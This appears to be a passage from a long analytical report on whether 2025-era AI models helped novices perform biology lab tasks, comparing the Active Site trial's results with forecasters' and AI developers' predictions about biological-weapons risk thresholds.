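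The staff who scored the work didn't know which group it came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the money and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues wrote that funders had no authority over the design.

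### What the novices achieved

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
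| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Some of these percentages were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. None of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without (p = 0.025). This is some evidence of a real effect, but the comparison leaves out the people who gave up and is one of several.

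The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people attempted every task and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI models helped people progress.

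After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the results of all five tasks. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so each task's estimate depends partly on the results of the others, and it allows for differences in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5 percent probability that access helped at all. The plain average of the five ratios in the table is 1.25, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

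Differences between people mattered a good deal. Of the nine people in the internet-only group who produced the virus, five also managed the cloning. Fewer than two would have done so if skill at cloning were unrelated to skill at the other tasks. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted who would succeed at cell culture, but earlier experience in biology did not. RAND had similarly concluded from its planning trial that who took part mattered more than whether they had access to a model. The average result for 77 volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to what an unusually able and determined novice could do.

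### What nine successes can and cannot exclude

The researchers had planned for many more successes. From pilot tests they expected 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks, and with about 75 people in each group they would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. The small number of successes limits what the trial can show:

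1. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate with models is probably between 2 and 13 percent. With 5 among 76, the rate without them is probably between 3 and 15 percent.
2. The ratio of the two rates could be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.
3. If models had really raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36 percent of the time. If they had raised it to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent.

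The trial therefore shows that the models of mid-2025 could not make even a quarter of novices competent at this work in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the small number who succeed. That would matter for security, because the worry has always been that a few people among a great many would succeed.

The results can also be compared with the uplift thresholds that Anthropic intended for real-world trials, which were 2.8 times for acceptable risk and 5 times for significant added risk. The ranges for the core tasks and the typical task both end at 2.62, just under the lower threshold, so even the highest uplift in either range would count as acceptable. This is reassuring about the laboratory stage, but Anthropic's thresholds were for a whole weapons project, and Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. A model might help more with planning than with laboratory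 work.

### What 77 forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
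| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of 12 percent for the internet-only group was higher than the observed rate, but chance could explain the difference. The forecast of 27 percent for the model group was much worse. It implied that about 21 of the 77 people would succeed, and only four did. Even if the true rate had been 16 percent, as the superforecasters predicted, so few people would have succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

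The trial does not rule out the forecast that models would roughly double the success rate, because its wide range includes a ratio of 2.3. Someone who expected both groups to do badly, but the model group to do twice as well, might still be right.

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of FRI's resamplings of the data. A likely explanation is that people who have done a procedure for years forget how much they had to learn. The physicists Collins studied had similar trouble saying which of their habits mattered, and Active Site's own experts also expected the protocols to be easier than they were. The virologists mainly misjudged how well novices would do. They expected the smallest proportional gain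 from models of any group, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the Bayesian estimate.

FRI also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change makes sense. For example, a forecaster who thought novices with models accounted for a tenth of the risk would lower the total by at most a tenth, even after learning that models gave novices no help.

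The forecasters raised the median to 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of the model group and 5 percent of the control group succeeded. The experts in FRI's earlier survey had gone from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on the assumption that a model had matched a team of virologists on a written test. The panels and their definitions of an outbreak differed, but laboratory success by novices is much stronger evidence of danger than a test score, so the comparison is another reason to doubt the earlier survey's fivefold increase.

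### Two smaller laboratory pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had claimed. It added that the trial was very small and the protocols fairly simple. A model also has hardly any room to help when nearly everyone succeeds without one. Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, which was evidently the Active Site trial.

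The other pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), came out of the work at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had begun in 2024. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology lab tried to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would appear about a quarter of the time.

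Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot's success rates don't show what either group could have done alone. The observers' findings are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could speak and process video, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. People found o1 more accurate, but its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, which would leave plenty of room for uplift. But if the tasks are also too hard for nearly everyone with a model, there are too few successes to compare, as Active Site's trial showed. The most informative task is one that a fair number of people fail without a model but could complete with good advice. Of the tasks in that trial, cell culture came closest to this and produced the clearest evidence that models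 help.

### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

Models of the same generation made a much larger difference when novices worked on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices worked either with models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or with only the internet. Ten of them had no scientific background and answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single computing task.

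Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. They described novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while expert virologists average about 22 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

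Novices using the models still did worse than the models alone on most of the tests. On one test of molecular biology, models scored 49.2 percent by themselves and novices using them scored 25.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues thought that people's poor judgment about when to rely on the models might partly explain the gap, but they did not establish the cause. A model's own score was a poor guide to what a novice could do with it, even on tests that involved no laboratory work.

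The one exception to the gains was a long task in designing a virology workflow, on which novices with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspected that this removed most of the models' advantage, which was in finding the right information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable.

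Nearly 90 percent of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence of how well the protections companies introduced in 2025 worked, because Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11 percent of participants used it.

Zhang and colleagues went further than their evidence in suggesting that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge." Nobody in the study handled any equipment, and the researchers acknowledged that it was an open question how the results would carry over to a laboratory. The Active Site trial, which used many of the same models, provides the best available evidence on this question and suggests that much of the gain does not carry over.

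### Is practical skill still the barrier?

One explanation is the skeptics' original argument that information is not what holds novices back. Experts wrote the questions in tests like the VCT, using technical language. A novice at the bench has to notice a problem, describe it, and recognize a bad answer, and such tests measure none of these skills. Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

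The trial also supports Ho and Berg's conclusion in 2025 that developers' tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs. Active Site had chosen its models for their high scores on the VCT and two other tests. If those scores had been a good measure of the danger from novices, the model group should have done much better. Even a model that outscores 94 percent of virologists on a test may give a novice little extra help in the laboratory.

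The UK AI Security Institute had already taken a similar view when it presented its 2025 trends report, cautioning that knowledge alone was far from enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an academic review from September, still describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, and calls the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks mixed.

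However, the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Cell culture depends heavily on hands-on skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it is the task where models most clearly helped. Models gave no visible help with molecular cloning, where part of the difficulty was choosing the right DNA sequences and reagents. People with models asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the right ones, because the models often got the sequences and reagents wrong. The UK institute had found the same weakness when it asked models to design plasmids. Better models could correct such errors even if novices' hands-on skills didn't improve.

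In 2025, researchers at RAND argued that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier to biological weapons. The cell culture results support this view, as does the fact that five people finished all three core tasks with only the internet. Video may have helped, because it passes on some of the skill that Collins's physicists could learn only from one another. Both groups had access to video, so its effect doesn't appear as uplift from models. But even in a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials, more than 80 percent of participants failed at cloning, and about the same share failed to produce the virus. Tacit knowledge may be easier to get than it was in the 1970s, but most of these novices did not get enough of it, or of something else they needed, in eight weeks.

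### Or did the trial underestimate the models?

The other explanation is that the trial understates what models can do for a determined attacker. Its participants had little practice using models. Despite the training, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, though a model would need a picture of a struggling culture to give advice about it. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better alone than with novices, which also suggests that people with more practice could get more out of the models.

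The evidence is mixed. In the Active Site trial, people who used models more did not succeed at cell culture more often. That counts against the idea that more use would have been enough, but doesn't rule it out, because people who are struggling may ask the models more questions.

The trial was also short. Its 39 sessions came to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while Anthropic's 2024 threshold allowed an attacker up to a year. The model group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step, so a longer trial might have turned some of that lead into finished tasks, but it might equally have let the control group catch up. Participants also had to stop working on the tasks when they left the lab, a restriction an attacker would not face.

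The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not be a good estimate of the worst case, since newer models and specialized tools make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols. The 2026 review adds that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan, use tools and act on the results.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't ask anyone to join the stages together. This probably raised the success rates of both groups, so the 5 to 7 percent who finished were still far from being able to complete a real project alone. The effect on the gap between the groups is less clear, because a model might help a good deal with finding suppliers or planning a sequence of stages, and the trial tested neither.

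The trial is strong evidence that the models' test scores in mid-2025 did not prove novices could do expert laboratory work. But one of the clearest failures, in cloning, came from the models' own mistakes, so the trial is only weak evidence that a lack of practical skill will hold back people with better models.

### No laboratory trial yet with the models of 2026

By early October 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial that compared novices with and without the models of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with trained biologists either, who could catch a model's errors and would probably benefit sooner.

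After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. They had originally forecast 27 percent for 2025. They may have overcorrected, since a single trial with four successes is weak evidence for expecting so little progress in five years, and forecasters in FRI's earlier survey had predicted far too slow a rise in test scores.

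Repeating the study at the same size could not test those forecasts well. In a group of 77, the difference between 5.2 and 7 percent is one or two people. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a true doubling from 6.6 percent. They could use fewer people by giving participants more time, or by choosing tasks that about half of the control group can complete.

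## Which forecasts were right, and what reasoning produced them?

The forecasters with the best record predicted test scores or developers' decisions. Nobody has yet confirmed a forecast that models would give novices real help. Biology experts expected models to take years longer than they did to match a team of virologists, while a different panel expected novices using models to do about five times as well in the laboratory as they did.

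The table compares the dated forecasts with the three meanings of crossing a threshold. A dash means the forecast did not concern that kind of crossing.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Score | Decision | Real-world ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" in two to three years that models without safeguards fill in all the missing steps | Yes: models beat expert virologists by early 2025 | Yes: from May 2025 | Not shown |
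| Casagrande, December 2023 | Models that truly aid misuse might exist within a year | Partly: models matched experts on some written tests in 2024 | No: no developer acted in 2024 | Not shown |
| Amodei, November 2024 | ASL-3 plausible in 2025, very surprising if it took until 2030 | – | Yes: May 2025 | – |
| Binksmith and colleagues' respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | 30% chance that OpenAI reports High by the end of 2025 | – | Yes, as a precaution: July 2025 | – |
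| Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts, December 2024 to February 2025 | A model matches the best virology team after 2030 | Too late by more than five years | – | – |
| The same experts | Models enable non-experts to make live influenza virus, mostly 2030–2040 | – | – | Still open |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that the next model needs ASL-3 safeguards | – | Yes, as a precaution: May 2025 | Not shown |
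| OpenAI, February to June 2025 | Models will soon reach High | – | Yes, as a precaution: July 2025 | Not shown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's laboratory panel, after August 2025 | 27% of novices with models and 12% without complete the core tasks | – | – | Too high: 5.2% and 6.6% |

The skeptics are missing from the table because they gave no dates.

### Grading the 30 percent forecast

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

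The median respondent to AI Digest's survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for weapons risk in 2025. There are two ways to grade that answer:

1. If OpenAI's precautionary rating counts as the event, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50 percent.
2. If only demonstrated help for novices counts, the event didn't happen, and the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09, much better than answering 50 percent.

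A more worried respondent who answered 80 percent would score 0.04 the first way and 0.64 the second, so the ranking of the two respondents depends on which way is used.

The first grade fits AI Digest's wording better, because the question was about what OpenAI would report. The second is closer to what many respondents had in mind, since they argued about whether models could help novices.

A single bad score doesn't prove bad judgment either. If the true chance was 30 percent, a respondent who said so would score 0.49 three times in ten and average 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). The two other OpenAI ratings that resolved add a little evidence. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity and 65 percent for autonomy, and both events happened, for scores of 0.16 and 0.12. The three forecasts average 0.26 if the weapons question counts as Yes, which is no better than answering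 50 percent every time, and 0.12 if it counts as No, which is respectable.

### Amodei's two to three years

The window Amodei gave the Senate ran from July 25, 2025 to July 25, 2026. It closely matched the timing of developers' decisions. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards two months before the window opened, OpenAI eight days before, and Google a week after. The window also matched the test scores well.

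Amodei forecast that, without safeguards, models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces. At the start of the forecast window, the best models couldn't do this even for harmless work, as their cloning mistakes in the Active Site trial showed. The models of 2026 may be good enough, but nobody published a laboratory trial of them before the window ended. The absence of an attack is weak evidence either way, because developers did add safeguards.

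He appears to have correctly predicted when developers would lose confidence that their models were safe. His stronger prediction, that models would be able to supply everything an attacker lacked, remains unproven.

### Extrapolating from computing power

Amodei derived his date for biological risk from growth in chips and algorithms. In his testimony, he defined "medium-term risks" as those that would arrive in two to three years, a group that also included the misuse of chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity, and shifts in the balance of power between nations. The biology date was therefore mostly a general forecast about AI, supported by Anthropic's finding that models could already fill in some of the steps.

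That was enough to predict scores, because biology tests depend on the same reading, recall and reasoning that improve across most subjects as models get better. One of his three factors, the effectiveness of the algorithms used in training, was also broad enough to cover at least part of the gains from reasoning models, which he had not specifically predicted. This breadth made the forecast more robust, but it also meant that almost any source of progress would have fit.

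Some independent evidence suggests that trend lines are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute found no evidence that even the median beat the formula.

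The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance, three on written tests and one on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts had given them 24.6 percent.

However, individuals also failed to beat a second formula, which assumed nothing would change. Both formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened. The tournament supports starting a forecast from a trend more strongly than it supports trusting any particular trend in AI.

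### Extrapolating from test scores

Forecasters who start from test scores don't have to convert computing power into scores, and they can be accurate to within a few points over a year. AI Digest's respondents also predicted the best results on five tests of coding, computer use, cybersecurity and mathematics. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, which measures machine learning research and scores a strong human solution as 1, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

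The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterward were about 10 points too high, so the median for the whole group fell in between.

The worst miss among the five was on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where respondents predicted 62 percent and the best model reached 82. Epoch AI thought this was partly because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. Binksmith and colleagues had also given respondents too low a starting point. They said the best score so far was 35 percent, not knowing that US government testers had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts also didn't know how well models were already doing on the virology test. In both cases, extending the trend from up-to-date scores would probably have produced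 a closer forecast.

This method fails when forecasters use a score to predict something that nobody has tracked. Respondents could give a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. On a widely used coding test, 87 percent of the ranges contained it. On the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58 percent did, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the true figure. Only 70 percent of the ranges were right on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, so the contrast isn't perfect. Still, Epoch AI suggested that forecasters do worse on real-world effects because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

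Biology has even less data of this kind. Revenue has a figure for every year, but only one sizeable laboratory trial has been run with novices. Forecasters overestimated how much models would help in that trial but underestimated revenue, so no simple rule such as "expect less than the scores suggest" would have corrected both errors.

### Developers' warnings about their next model

Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public a few months before they acted, and both were right. Both also reasoned by extrapolation, but from results that outsiders couldn't see. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue" and its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future." OpenAI tests its models on biology during training, so it can know how the next model performs long before anyone else does.

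These warnings are weaker evidence of foresight than their record suggests, because both companies were predicting their own actions. Once Anthropic had decided to protect its next model regardless of how skilled it was at biology, almost no level of skill could have made the warning look wrong.

OpenAI's February forecast, read literally, has still not been confirmed, because the company predicted that models would *cross* the threshold. In its account of *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a later model specialized in biology, OpenAI was still only "treating" the launch as High, as it had with GPT-5.5, although the specialized model scored 63.2 percent on a private test called Labwork Bench, compared with 55.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

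The warnings were still useful because they gave the company a few months, which was enough time to prepare classifiers and account monitoring. Outsiders were best placed to check a warning, but they could not recruit 150 novices, run an eight-week trial and publish the results before the company acted on it.

### Reasoning from what limits weapons-making

The skeptics, who reasoned from the history of weapons programs and laboratories, explained long before the Active Site trial why novices with good information might still fail at lab work. Their approach succeeded on this question, where extrapolation was least useful.

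But the skeptics' theory didn't imply whether 1 percent or 30 percent of novices would succeed, or how good a model would have to be to change the answer. Peppin and colleagues argued that answering whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound model of the threat and a robust way to test it. The skeptics had a better account of the threat than most forecasters did, but they had no good test of it until 2026.

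The test scores also counted against part of the theory. o3 easily beat the experts on SecureBio's virology test, which asks about undocumented laboratory experience. A model trained mostly on text should have struggled with such questions if practical knowledge stays with the people who have done the work. Models had evidently absorbed, or could work out, much of what specialists thought had to be learned in the laboratory. The remaining part of the theory is the narrower claim that a novice may be unable to use this knowledge.

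### What the laboratory result can decide

In the laboratory study, novices with models finished the core tasks no more often than novices without them. This is a serious problem for people who cite the models' scores and the companies' announcements as evidence that extrapolation produced the best forecasts. The extrapolators' warnings mattered only if better answers from models would let more people do the laboratory work.

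It is possible to estimate how much this result should change someone's mind. For each possible effect of the models, take the control group's success rate that best fits the data, then calculate how likely the observed successes (4 of 77 with models, 5 of 76 without) would be:

| Possible true effect of models | How much better "no effect" explains the result |
|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | about 2.6 times |
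| Success rate triples | about 7 times |
| Success rate rises fivefold | about 38 times |

Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should now favor no effect by about 72 percent to 28, a modest shift. Someone who had expected a fivefold effect, the size that Anthropic associated with significant added risk, should mostly abandon that expectation, at least for the models of mid-2025 and this kind of work. The calculation leaves out the intermediate steps, where the group with models was usually ahead, so it probably understates the case for a small effect.

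The trial therefore refutes the strongest version of the extrapolators' claim but leaves the moderate version open. It doesn't clearly support the skeptics either, since they would have predicted little or no benefit, and the data are consistent with both that and a doubling.

The virologists forecast poorly on more than the main result. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked its 77 forecasters on 12 questions whose answers were known. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with none of the 17 virologists. If group membership made no difference, the top 15 would include no virologists less than 2 percent of the time, though the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary.

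Superforecasters had been the less accurate group on AI tests in the 2022 tournament. One explanation is that they tend to expect little change, which hurt their accuracy when scores were rising quickly but helped it when most novices failed. Which group looks more accurate depends largely on the kind of outcome, so a good record of forecasting test scores is a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts about laboratory work. The institute also found no consistent relationship in the tournament between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term catastrophic risks.

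### When developers judge their own forecasts

Anthropic set the CBRN-3 threshold, predicted that its next model might need the safeguards, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Its chief executive had made two of the forecasts in the table and was one of the two people with the final say. Similarly, at OpenAI, a group of internal leaders assesses the risks and advises management, and a board committee provides oversight.

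Research on conflicts of interest suggests distrusting announcements that favor whoever chose and paid the evaluator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, whom factories chose and paid. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, the auditors falsely passed far fewer factories.

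If AI companies are under similar pressure, their claims that a model is safely below a threshold deserve the most distrust. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead made announcements that committed them to extra safeguards and inconvenienced some customers. Such announcements are usually more credible than denials because they go against the company's own interest.

This reply is good but incomplete, because a company whose safeguards are ready can benefit from looking powerful and careful. The announcement also made Amodei's earlier warnings look accurate. The announcement is therefore credible evidence that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, but weak evidence that his forecast was correct.

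SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-5.5 before its release and published the scores, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's account of the model's virology knowledge. But OpenAI still decides how to respond to those scores. In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that it would be natural for third parties and government to take a lead in this kind of testing, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee it.

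Three years later, companies still make the decisions. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute wrote that even the leaders in safety were "retreating from prior commitments."

The best way to grade forecasts is against outcomes that the forecaster doesn't control. AI Digest's respondents had no influence over OpenAI's rating, and the laboratory panel had none over the trial, whose main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. These forecasts therefore deserve more weight than the developers' correct predictions about themselves.

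### How doubt moves the date

Anthropic's rule makes a "crossing" easier to predict, because doubt about whether a model has reached the threshold is enough to trigger the safeguards. Amodei made his ASL-3 forecast the month after the rule took effect.

To see how much the rule can matter, suppose models' ability rises by 10 points a year toward a danger level of 100, and the tests can be wrong by 20 points in either direction. The developer can no longer rule out danger once a model scores 80, two years before models actually reach 100. If better tests halve the error, the developer can rule out danger until a model scores 90, so the announcement comes a year later even though the models are the same.

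Readers can easily miss the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic is treating as if it had. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about it.

Forecasts could still be wrong under this rule. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and found the model far enough below the threshold not to need the safeguards, so anyone who had predicted safeguards for that model would have been wrong. It is also useful to predict when a developer will no longer have enough evidence that its models are safe, because that is when it needs the safeguards, but this is different from predicting when novices will be able to make weapons.

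### Changed questions, related events and vague words

The weapons question in AI Digest's survey was hard to settle because OpenAI had rewritten the definition it relied on. The organizers changed their minds about how it should resolve, and Metaculus still showed no resolution for its version in July 2026. Metaculus' question *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* resolved as Yes without this difficulty, because OpenAI had given a model that rating before it replaced the framework.

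The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed that a forecasting question should be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what any word means. AI Digest's question would fail this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "treated as High" is the same as "having a score of High," and which framework applies. The organizers could have asked separately about precautionary and definite ratings, and said in advance how they would resolve the question if OpenAI changed its categories.

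A harder problem is that the events were few and closely related. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* presents the safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as responses to the same development, models becoming "sufficiently knowledgeable." If that is right, predicting all three announcements was closer to making one correct prediction than three. One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, since an event that happens favors a forecaster who gave it a 60 percent chance over one who gave it 30 percent by only 2 to 1.

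Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI on tests unrelated to virology, so the biology experts' late date was probably not a fluke. But the tournament results depended on the same general progress in AI, so they aren't fully independent evidence, and they contain no information about weapons.

Vague wording also makes it harder to show that a forecast was wrong. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. If Anthropic's "substantial probability" of February 2025 covered the same range, the forecast's Brier score after the May activation could be anywhere from 0.64 (very poor) to 0.04 (excellent).

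Anthropic's 2023 forecast was vague, but the phrase "rather than five or more" means it will have failed if models still can't provide this help after July 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts took a larger risk of being wrong by giving dates for a named test with a defined human team. Their forecast looks worse than Amodei's partly because it was specific enough for others to prove wrong.
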